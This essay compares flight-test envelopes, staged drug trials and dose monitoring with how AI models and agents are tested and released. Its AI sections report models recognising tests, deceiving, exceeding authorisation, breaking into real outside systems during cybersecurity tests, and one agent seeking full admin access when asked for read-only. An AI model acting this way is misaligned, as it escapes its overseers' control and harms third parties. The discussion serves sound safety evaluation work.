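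Nobody knows why Apt turned so early. He had practised in the simulator, but it was new and many pilots distrusted it. The Air Force was due to hand the aircraft to NACA by 1 October. According to NASA, the Air Force had obtained a two-month extension to qualify Apt and attempt Mach 3, but Edwards AFB, where the X-2 flew, denies that the extension was explicitly for a final speed attempt. With four days left before the handover, there was little time for another flight to measure stability between Mach 2.4 and Mach 3.

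### The Gulfstream G650 in 2011

Gulfstream had the measurements it needed when it tested the G650, a business jet, but misread them. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle of attack becomes too large, and close to the ground this happens at a smaller angle. For a take-off on 2 April 2011 at Roswell, New Mexico, Gulfstream predicted a stall at 13.1 degrees and set the cockpit warning for 12.3. During a simulated engine failure, the right wing stalled at 11.2 degrees, before any warning. The wingtip struck the runway, and all four people on board died in the fire that followed.

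The aircraft had rolled unexpectedly on take-off twice before. In November 2010 the team blamed the pilot for raising the nose too far and repeated the test immediately. When it happened again in March 2011, the lead flight-test engineer worried that the aircraft had stalled. But the recorded angle was 11.5 degrees, below the predicted minimum of 13 for a stall, so he and a senior test pilot blamed a sideways disturbance, made worse because a stabilising system was switched off. Later analysis showed that both events were stalls, so the engineer and pilot had used the prediction to dismiss evidence against it. The NTSB found that the data from the two events would have been enough to correct the prediction.

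A second discrepancy was visible before the accident. All 11 take-offs completed that day exceeded the target speed at a height of 35 feet by 4 to 12 knots. The team attributed this to faulty piloting technique and had the pilot raise the nose sooner, which brought the wing closer to a stall. After the accident, Gulfstream recalculated the target speed for the fatal take-off and raised it from 135 knots to 150.

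The lead engineer had given the crew a stop rule, which was to abandon a take-off if the nose rose to 11 degrees. But he had not told them how long after lift-off the limit applied, and Gulfstream's pilots and engineers understood such limits differently. Two take-offs before the crash, the nose reached 11 degrees half a second after lift-off, and the engineer praised the result as an improvement. Gulfstream also had no adequate procedure to make senior engineers review an unexpected result before testing continued. Under the Navy manual, by contrast, after an unexpected result "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained".

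Gulfstream wanted the G650 certified by the third quarter of 2011 and had promised that it could take off from a 6,000-foot runway, which required low take-off speeds. The NTSB concluded that schedule pressure and weak technical oversight made people reluctant to question assumptions or draw attention to odd behaviour. Pressure is probably not the whole explanation. Gulfstream had thoroughly investigated similar rolls in two earlier programmes, but in one the wingtip hit the runway and in the other the aircraft landed hard. Federal officials were also taking part in those tests, which Gulfstream's chief test pilot thought might account for the extra attention. The two G650 rolls did no damage, so they were easier to explain away. The aircraft was certified in September 2012, about a year late.

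### Driverless cars

The rollout of driverless cars is the closest AI counterpart to flight testing. A driverless car's envelope is called its operational design domain, which specifies the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the car may drive itself. In 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix, where the streets are wide and the weather is mostly dry. It then moved into San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, and began taking the public on freeways only in November 2025. It left cities with snowy winters until later.

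In a study published in 2025, Waymo's researchers counted crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. They used police reports and mileage data to estimate how often human drivers crash on ordinary streets in the same areas. Compared with that estimate, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or death.

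These differences are large, and the comparison is much better evidence than a count of miles without a baseline. But it was not randomised, the company analysed its own product, and the researchers had to estimate how many minor human crashes go unreported. The miles are also too few to compare deaths. At the 2023 national rate of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cover the same distance without a death about half the time. The comparison covers only the envelope of that period, so it cannot show how safe the cars are on freeways or in snow. Waymo also updates its software, so older versions drove some of the miles.

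Combinations cause trouble here too, since showing that a car can safely cross one junction with dark traffic lights doesn't show how a whole fleet will cope with thousands. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by its account they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm what to do, and the outage produced so many requests at once that some cars stopped and blocked the road.

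### What the axes would be for an agent

General-purpose agents have no agreed envelope. Its axes might include the length of a task, the number of tools, the damage a single action can do, how adversarial the text the agent reads is, and the number of other agents involved. A developer can expand some of these in small steps, for example by allowing tasks of ten minutes, then twenty. Subject matter can't be expanded this way, because no subject lies halfway between tax law and chemistry. Agents also have no known equivalent of dynamic pressure, which combines speed and altitude in one number and helps engineers order their test points by danger.

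If an agent's behaviour depends on ten conditions, each with three levels, varying one at a time from a safe starting point takes 21 tests, but testing every combination takes 59,049. Aircraft also face many combinations, but engineers can use physics to help identify the dangerous ones, as they did for the X-2, and a test pilot can then avoid them. An agent's users choose the combinations, and on its first day of general use, thousands of people may give it tasks that mix tools, instructions and documents in ways that nobody has tested.

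A developer can impose an envelope by limiting how long the agent works, which tools it can use and which actions need a person's approval. The developer can then widen these permissions gradually, or admit successive groups of users as a medical trial does. These limits make the agent's errors less harmful by restricting what it can do, but they don't restrict what it may encounter. An agent that can only read and answer email may still receive a message unlike any in its tests. The tests also need to be harsh enough to expose problems. A developer that tries only polite, ordinary requests may learn as little as the engineers who relied on rudder movements to provoke flutter.

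The stop rule is easier to transfer than the envelope because it does not require anyone to define the axes. Before each extension, a developer can write down what it expects and which results will stop the work. An unexplained result should stop the work even if it caused no harm, because the G650's two earlier rolls caused none either. Someone who is not responsible for the release date should judge whether the explanation is good enough for work to continue.

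## Staged trials in medicine and in AI releases

Researchers cannot take back a drug once it is in a volunteer's blood, so they limit the harm from a new drug by controlling how many people take it, and how much, until they know more. In a staged trial, each stage exposes more people than the last and begins only if the results so far are good enough. AI developers do something similar when they release a model to a few organisations before everyone else.

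### Trial phases

The FDA divides drug trials in people into four phases and gives these typical sizes:

| Phase | Main question | People in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What doses can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to help patients with the disease, and what are its common side effects? | Up to several hundred |
| 3 | Does it do more good than harm, compared with a dummy pill or an existing treatment? | 300 to 3,000 |
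| 4 | What happens in ordinary use after approval? | Several thousand |

In phase 3, researchers usually assign patients to the new drug or the comparison at random. This tends to balance the groups in every respect, including those nobody has thought of, so a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug, even if the researchers don't know how it works.

The FDA estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase 1, 33 per cent of those from phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those from phase 3. About 6 in every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 therefore get through all three.

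### The 3+3 rule

Phase 1 researchers have to raise the dose without knowing where serious harm begins. In cancer trials, where the volunteers are patients and some toxicity is expected, many use the 3+3 rule. They first define a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect bad enough to count against a higher dose. Then they proceed as follows:

1. Give the lowest dose to three patients and watch them for a set period, often three or four weeks.
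2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, give the next higher dose to three new patients.
3. If one of the three has one, treat three more patients at the same dose. Go up only if none of these three has one.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, stop raising the dose.
5. Recommend the next lower dose, after checking that no more than one of six patients had a dose-limiting toxicity there.

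If each patient at some dose has a probability p of a dose-limiting toxicity, the chance that the researchers go on to a higher dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance that none of three patients is affected, and the second is the chance that one is affected but none of the next three. The result is 91 per cent when p is 0.1, 49 per cent when p is 0.3 and 17 per cent when p is 0.5. The rule is therefore a crude way to find the right dose, but it puts very few people at risk. It depends on continuity, meaning that a slightly higher dose is not drastically more toxic, and on a short feedback delay, because harm that appears after the observation period comes too late to stop the next increase.

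### What 3,000 clean cases can exclude

Suppose that n people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each person independently has the same probability p of suffering it, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

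p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000. Even a large phase 3 trial cannot rule out a harm that affects one person in 1,000, because about one in twenty trials of that size would miss it by chance. About three in four would miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000. If ten million people later took the drug, that rarer harm would affect about 1,000 of them, and doctors would probably discover it only after approval.

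### Two trials that went wrong

On 13 March 2006, researchers at a private unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave six healthy men the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412. They started the infusions about ten minutes apart. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated, a far larger margin than the customary factor of 10 for a first dose in people. Within 90 minutes all six men had a violent inflammatory reaction, and their organs began to fail. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

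Researchers later found a likely reason why tests in monkeys had not predicted the reaction. TGN1412 activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The human cells that probably caused the reaction carry this receptor, but the corresponding cells in those monkeys do not. Applying a safety factor to the monkeys' dose therefore gave little protection. A British expert group recommended that researchers base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, and that they treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next.

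In January 2016, researchers in Rennes, France, were testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme called FAAH. Studies in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had given no clear warning of the brain injuries that followed. Eighty-four volunteers had already taken the drug without serious harm, in single doses of up to 100 mg or daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days. The researchers then gave six other men 50 mg a day. On the fifth day one of them fell ill and went to hospital. The other five received their next dose the following morning. The man who first fell ill died, and others suffered brain injuries. A laboratory study in 2017 found that the drug also blocked several other enzymes that process fats in nerve cells, though nobody has proved that this caused the injuries.

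In 2007, European guidelines adopted sentinel dosing, which means treating one volunteer before the others. A 2017 revision extended it to every new dose group unless researchers can justify leaving it out. Sentinel dosing could have spared most of the men in London, but it would have helped much less in Rennes, where waiting a day after the first dose would have revealed nothing. A rule to stop all dosing when the first man in Rennes went to hospital would have spared the others at least one dose.

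### A trial of AI in breast screening

Some AI tools are well suited to conventional medical trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, an AI program first scored each mammogram for risk, and then usually two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest.

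Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut their reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, at about 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference was not statistically significant, even with 106,000 women in the trial. But the trial's main purpose was to check that the AI method was not worse, and the results are good evidence that it was not.

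A program like this is easy to test because it receives one kind of image and produces one kind of result, and researchers can later count the cancers it helped find and those it missed. A radiologist still makes the decision, and the program cannot react to being in a trial. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that traditional methods work well for a single task but not for hundreds or thousands. Testing 1,000 uses of a general-purpose model on 3,000 cases each would take three million cases, and the developer might replace the model before the testing was finished.

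The Swedish trial is also unusually large. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to find and sort 8,532 registered trials of medical AI. Only 30.5 per cent were randomised, and the median enrolment was 193 people. If a trial of that size recorded no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 64, by the rule of three. Rokach identified just 184 trials of systems that can adjust treatment without a person reviewing each decision, and 68 per cent of those trials involved controlling blood sugar, which doctors can measure quickly and repeatedly.

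Even a large trial provides little evidence about a later version of the same tool. Rokach calls clinical AI a moving target because suppliers may retrain and update it, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. A hospital that installs a new version of a screening program therefore needs evidence that it still performs like the version in the trial.

### Silent trials

Before an AI tool affects any patient, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the tool processes real cases but nobody uses its output to decide on care. Rokach classified 1,802 of the registered trials, or 21 per cent, as silent.

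*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes four stages for evaluating a system that coordinates several medical AI tools. Developers would first validate each tool separately. In the second stage, a silent trial, the system would record which tools it would have used, which safety checks it would have triggered, and how often its plan disagreed with the clinicians'. The third stage would be a trial in actual care, with clinicians keeping the final say, and the fourth would be continuous monitoring. Xu and colleagues insist that success in the silent trial does not by itself justify letting the system influence care.

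This caution is sensible, because a silent trial protects patients by hiding the tool's output from doctors, and so cannot show whether doctors would follow bad advice or start ignoring a tool that raised too many alarms. It also reveals less about an agent than about a program that gives a single answer. If an agent proposes a different first step from the one the doctor took, the patient's record shows only what happened after the doctor's choice, not how the agent would have dealt with the consequences of its own.

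### Staged releases of general-purpose models

AI developers also expand access to general-purpose models in stages, but much faster. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted its use for an initial period before giving more staff access. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began giving the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days are enough to notice a fault that appears quickly and often, but a harm like the one in Rennes could easily emerge after the next group had gained access. A staged rollout is also a controlled trial only if the developer compares the new model's results with those of a suitable alternative.

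Early testing can still find faults in time to fix them. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, describes its tests of a later OpenAI model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October, 22 days before the public release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so the fault had weakened one layer of protection but had not exposed users on this test.

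### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was better than earlier ones in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Ayobami, 2026, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond a request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on both of the relevant tests.

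The decision is evidence that internal tests can stop a release, since OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product. Outside experts mostly welcomed it but did not want to depend on such decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for government-led regulation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

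The comparison with medicine supports Barez. Drug companies also pay for and often run their own trials, but a regulator examines the data and decides whether they can sell the drug. OpenAI set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, tested the model and judged the result itself. Baronchelli noted that the information released at the time did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. This is a serious difficulty for any developer that wants to repair a model and try again, because a test provides weaker evidence once the developer has trained against it. Developers can partly address this by keeping some tests out of training. For example, OpenAI used prompts from two sets of attacking programs to test how well GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to get around its safeguards,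 but used only one set to generate training data.

### Models that recognise a test

New tests help less if a model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do so. A model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one.

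If an unsafe model can recognise a test, a pass is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, that safe models pass a test 95 per cent of the time, and that unsafe models pass 10 per cent of the time when they don't recognise it. If unsafe models never recognise the test, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50 to about 90 per cent. If they recognise it 80 per cent of the time and always behave well when they do, they pass 82 per cent of the time, and a pass raises the probability of safety only to about 54 per cent. A failure is still informative, because it raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to about 78 per cent.

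GPT-6 Astra had this problem. Transformer, a publication about AI that strongly criticised the release, reports that the model's chain of thought mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor's did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In a revision of the system card six days after the release, OpenAI acknowledged that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

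OpenAI also had evidence from a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Tasks from real work are probably harder to recognise as tests, so this is stronger evidence than a good score on an artificial puzzle. But even a perfect record on 54,000 tasks would leave an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such misbehaviour, and that bound would apply to real use only if the tasks were representative and the model behaved the same way outside the simulation.

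Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. When GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations, it often considered that its surroundings might not be real. It might have been more careful if it had believed the attacks could hurt someone. But Transformer also reports AISI's warning that other models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their authorisation in the real world.

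### Tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

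OpenAI had similar failures. Ayobami reports that agents built with OpenAI's models inappropriately accessed US federal agency websites, an Australian government health statistics portal and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings with the Australian agencies sooner.

These tests were supposed to be bounded trials, but their worst outcomes affected people who had not agreed to take part. The volunteers in London had at least consented, and doctors were nearby when they fell ill. The recombinant DNA researchers also had two separate protections against an escape, so that one would remain if the other failed. Anthropic's tests were weaker in this respect, because telling a model that nothing around it is real gives it less reason for restraint, and its restraint is the protection that would matter most if the isolation failed.

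OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident with stricter isolation and monitoring, and it paused non-compliant internal work until that work met the new requirements. Developers could also borrow sentinel dosing by running one agent in a new test environment and checking everything it reached before starting more. But a single agent would not reveal every danger. Baronchelli says his research shows that group size can change how interacting agents behave, and hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would therefore need to add agents in steps, as doctors increase a dose, and check the results before each step.

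## Dose titration and drug-level monitoring

A staged trial can find a dose that suits most patients, but not the right dose for a particular one. Two people who take the same dose may have very different amounts of the drug in their blood, and may react differently to the same amount. When the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one is narrow, doctors start with the usual dose and adjust it for each patient.

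### Adjusting by response or by blood level

Titration means adjusting a dose according to the patient's response. Doctors use it for warfarin, which makes blood clot more slowly. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause fatal bleeding. Warfarin was first sold as rat poison, and *The Steps to Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* (Buclin, Thoma and colleagues, 2020) explains that it became a human medicine in the 1950s only because doctors could measure how long a patient's blood took to clot. They now express the result as the international normalised ratio (INR), which is about 1 in a healthy person who takes no warfarin. The usual target is between 2 and 3. If the ratio is 1.6, the doctor raises the dose slightly, and if it is 4, the doctor lowers it, without needing to know how much warfarin is in the blood. Warfarin takes several days to have its full effect, so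 the doctor waits before judging the change.

Therapeutic drug monitoring means adjusting a dose according to the measured level of the drug in the blood. The doctor aims for the therapeutic range, the levels at which most patients benefit without serious toxicity. A blood level is only a proxy measure for the patient's health, so Buclin and colleagues prefer a direct measure of the response, such as the INR, where a quick one exists. They recommend considering monitoring when a drug also meets these conditions:

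- Levels differ widely between patients on the same dose, but stay fairly steady in each patient.
- The level predicts both benefit and harm, and the effects reverse when the level changes.
- The gap between an effective level and a toxic one is narrow.
- Treatment is important enough, and lasts long enough, to justify the effort.

### Lithium after the first poisonings

Lithium is hard to titrate by response because its main use is to prevent episodes of illness that may be months apart. *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025) describes a 1967 study in which patients had relapsed about every eight months before they took lithium. A doctor who raised the dose only after a relapse could need years to find the right dose.

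The case of John Cade's first lithium patient, known as WB, shows how badly adjusting a dose by symptoms could go. WB recovered from years of mania after Cade gave him lithium, but later he became manic whenever he stopped taking it and sick when he took it. In 1950 Cade withdrew the drug, restarted it when the mania became dangerous, and withdrew it again when WB grew miserable and weak. WB then had three seizures and died on 23 May. Cade recorded lithium poisoning as the cause and gave up his work on the drug. He had no measurement that could have shown lithium building up.

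Charles Noack and Edward Trautner, also working in Melbourne, began with Cade's doses but measured lithium in their patients' blood with a flame photometer, which identifies an element by the light it gives off in a flame. None of their roughly 100 patients died or suffered serious poisoning. The average blood level was about 1.0 milliequivalent per litre, a unit for dissolved salts. Fountoulakis credits Trautner and his colleagues with identifying the range that made lithium safe and effective, and thinks later writers have barely acknowledged this. Mogens Schou built on their work, and a better photometer made monitoring more precise from 1958.

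Noack and Trautner also watched for symptoms and reduced or stopped the lithium when these appeared, so the blood test was not solely responsible for their record. Blood levels also did not neatly separate poisoned patients from the rest. The highest level they saw, 2.1, was in a patient with no signs of poisoning, and Schou found no strong correlation between level and toxicity among his own patients. A therapeutic range describes where problems become likely in a group of patients, but an individual patient may differ.

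For many drugs, a simple relation connects the dose to the level at which the blood settles:

steady level = dose rate / clearance.

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug in a given time. If a patient takes 240 mg a day and clears 24 litres a day, the level settles at 10 mg per litre. Doubling the dose doubles the level, and so does halving the clearance. The kidneys clear lithium more slowly when a patient is dehydrated or develops kidney disease, so doctors keep testing patients even when their lithium dose has not changed. *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring in Psychiatry* puts the toxic dose at only about twice the beneficial one, so halving the clearance could poison a patient who is still taking the same dose.

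### Phenytoin and the last small increase

The epilepsy drug phenytoin does not follow this simple proportion, because the liver enzymes that remove it can work only so fast. At a blood level C, they remove it at the rate

Vmax × C / (Km + C),

where Vmax is the most they can remove in a day and Km is the level at which they work at half that rate. The level is steady when removal equals the daily dose D. Setting the two equal and solving for C gives

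C = Km × D / (Vmax − D).

Najim (2025), in *TDM of PHENYTOIN*, uses average values of 4 mg/L for Km and 500 mg a day for Vmax. The usual therapeutic range is 10 to 20 mg/L. The formula then gives these results:

| Daily dose (mg) | Steady level (mg/L) | Compared with the range | Effect on the level of 1 per cent more drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | Too low | Rises about 2.5 per cent |
| 400 | 16 | Within it | Rises about 5 per cent |
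| 450 | 36 | Toxic | Rises about 11 per cent |

The last increase is only 50 mg, half the size of the one before, but it more than doubles the phenytoin level. Above 30 mg/L, patients may slur their speech and lose their coordination. At 500 mg a day, the level never stabilizes and keeps rising for as long as the patient takes the drug. Below the limit, a small enough increase in dose still produces only a small increase in level, but the increase has to be smaller the closer the dose is to the limit.

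Feedback also slows as the dose rises and becomes more dangerous. Najim reports that the drug takes an average of about 5 days to reach a steady level at 300 mg a day and 15 days at 400 mg. A doctor who tests a patient after five days on the higher dose will therefore find a level that is still rising, and may wrongly conclude that the dose can be raised further.

### Finding the limit in one patient

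A new patient's Km and Vmax are unknown. Among adults, Km ranges from about 1 to 15 mg/L and Vmax from 1.5 to 14 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. The doctor can work out both values from two doses and the steady drug level each one produces, because each dose and its level give one equation in the two unknowns.

In Najim's teaching example, a 75 kg man takes phenytoin capsules totalling 400 mg a day, and his blood level settles at 6.2 mg/L. When the doctor raises the dose to 500 mg, the level reaches 22 and the man's eyes begin to flicker, an early sign of toxicity. A proportional rise would have brought the level to only 7.8, and a common correction for phenytoin's behaviour predicts between 9 and 10.4. The two measured levels give a Km of 2.4 mg/L and a Vmax of 510 mg a day, after allowing for the capsules being only 92 per cent phenytoin. From these values, the doctor can estimate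 that about 450 mg a day should give the desired level of 10. The doctor has found the limit by overshooting it slightly, which is acceptable because the first signs of toxicity are mild and the dose is easy to reduce.

Raising the dose in small steps can sometimes find the limit without exceeding it. In a training problem from the Association for Laboratory Medicine, a patient's level is 4.1 mg/L on 150 mg a day and 7.5 on 200 mg. The same equations predict about 15 on 250 mg, in the middle of the range, but about 44 on 300 mg, a dose that would leave an average patient's level too low. A small measurement error would change these predictions considerably. If the second level had been 7.0 or 8.0, the forecast for 250 mg would have been about 12 or 19. Even with the right equation, the doctor should therefore raise the dose only to 250 mg and measure again.

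A drug-level test can also mislead by accurately measuring the wrong quantity. About 90 per cent of the phenytoin in blood is normally bound to protein and only the unbound remainder is active, but a standard test measures the total. If illness or another drug raises the unbound share from 10 to 20 per cent, a total of 15 mg/L looks safe but includes 3 mg/L of active drug, well above the usual range of 1 to 2 mg/L.

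### When monitoring helps patients

Monitoring drug levels may not improve patients' health, even when the test is accurate and the target range is sensible. *Monitoring Antiepileptic Drugs* (St. Louis, 2009) reports a randomised trial in which doctors adjusted doses to reach target levels for some patients with epilepsy and used ordinary clinical judgement for others. The two groups did equally well on seizures and side effects. St. Louis still recommends measuring phenytoin, especially at higher doses, but warns doctors to "treat the patient, not the level". A patient who has no seizures at 6 mg/L does not need a higher dose just to reach the target range, and a level of 16 mg/L, which is within that range, does not mean the treatment is working if seizures continue.

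Two Norwegian trials, NOR-DRUM A and B, show that monitoring blood levels of infliximab can help at one stage of treatment and not at another. Doctors use this antibody against diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease. Many patients respond at first but later stop responding, often because the drug level falls too low or their immune systems make antibodies against the drug. In both trials, researchers randomly assigned patients to scheduled blood tests with dose adjustments or to standard treatment without them.

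*Effect of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring vs Standard Therapy During Infliximab Induction* (2021) reports the results of NOR-DRUM A, a trial of 411 adults starting infliximab at 21 hospitals. After 30 weeks, 50.5 per cent of the patients whose drug levels were monitored and 53.0 per cent of those on standard therapy were in remission, which was not a significant difference.

*Effect of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring vs Standard Therapy During Maintenance Infliximab Therapy* (Syversen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of NOR-DRUM B, a trial of 458 adults at 20 hospitals who had already taken infliximab for between 30 weeks and three years. Doctors measured the drug level of patients in the monitoring group at each infusion, and an algorithm recommended changes to the dose or interval to keep it between 3 and 8 mg/L. The disease stayed under control for all 52 weeks in 73.6 per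 cent of the monitored patients and 55.9 per cent of those on standard therapy. The adjusted difference was 17.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.0 to 26.2), or about one extra patient for every six monitored.

The monitored group and the comparison group received the same average dose of infliximab, 4.8 mg per kilogram, and had the same median drug level, 5.8 mg/L. By the end, however, the variance in drug levels was only a fifth as large in the monitored group. Monitoring seems to have worked by giving more to patients who had too little and less to those who had too much.

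Patients and doctors knew who was being monitored, which could have influenced their judgement of whether the disease had worsened. The result held when Syversen and colleagues excluded cases that rested on that judgement alone, although some of the remaining measures were also partly subjective. Most measures of illness at the final visit showed no significant difference between the groups, perhaps because doctors had already changed the treatment of patients who got worse. The trial is therefore good evidence that monitoring prevents flare-ups, but not that it prevents lasting damage.

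Syversen and colleagues suggest that monitoring did not help new patients because starting doses are high and early failures have causes other than a low drug level. This is plausible, but neither trial tested it. A later review, *Proactive therapeutic drug monitoring of biologic drugs*, combined five trials of infliximab in a total of 982 established patients and rated the evidence of benefit as low-certainty.

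Monitoring also fails if doctors do not act on the results. Buclin and colleagues found no overall benefit in their own trial of routine monitoring for the cancer drug imatinib, but many doctors had not followed the recommended dose changes. Patients whose doctors followed them fared better, though those doctors may have differed in other ways.

### An agent's permissions

People who use AI agents already practise a kind of titration, approving each action at first and giving the agent more freedom as it proves useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared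 with 5 per cent for new users. Many had therefore switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it before their 750th session. But if users widen permissions because nothing has gone wrong, they are relying on weak evidence. By the rule of three, 750 sessions without a serious accident are compatible with a rate as high as one accident in 250 sessions. A patient on too much phenytoin usually has symptoms before the worst harm, whereas an agent may show no sign of trouble until it deletes the wrong files.

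Permissions also lack a scale on which a small step has a small effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Five per cent had allowed every command. Another 43 per cent had allowed a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Two permissions may also be dangerous only in combination, as high speed and a high angle of attack were in the X-2. An example is letting an agent both read private files and send email.

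For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a blood level is a running count of risky actions. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Most were probably minor, since sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions, and it could not always distinguish real work from tests. More importantly, nobody has established what share would be safe. Lithium levels became useful once doctors had compared them with what happened to patients, and developers would have to compare the share of risky actions with the harm that followed.

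A low dose of permission can also lead to large harm if the agent can raise the dose. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the attempt. A hard limit on what the agent's account can do would protect against this better than choosing its tasks cautiously.

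### Length of unsupervised work

Time looks more like a dose because it has a unit and a true zero, and a developer can increase it one minute at a time. Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error. The chance of at least one error is about 1 per cent after 10 actions, 10 per cent after 100 and 63 per cent after 1,000. Risk rises smoothly in this example, so a shorter session makes an error less likely, but it doesn't limit the harm an error can do, and even the first action can be disastrous.

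Minutes are also a poor measure of how much an agent does. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. It calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a faster model does more in the same time and an agent can run others in parallel. One of its models has a mode that produces text 2.5 times as fast. In that mode, a 20-minute limit would allow as much work as 50 minutes in the slower one, like a tablet whose strength has changed but whose label has not. Counting actions would avoid part of this problem.

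Human review can saturate much as the liver does. Suppose one reviewer can check an average of 500 changes a day, and agents produce D changes a day. In a standard queueing model, where changes arrive at random and take varying times to check, the average number waiting or under review is

D / (500 − D).

The backlog follows the phenytoin formula with Km equal to 1. It is 1.5 changes when the agents make 300 a day, 4 at 400, 9 at 450 and 49 at 490. A team could measure its backlog and slow the agents down before the backlog starts to rise steeply.

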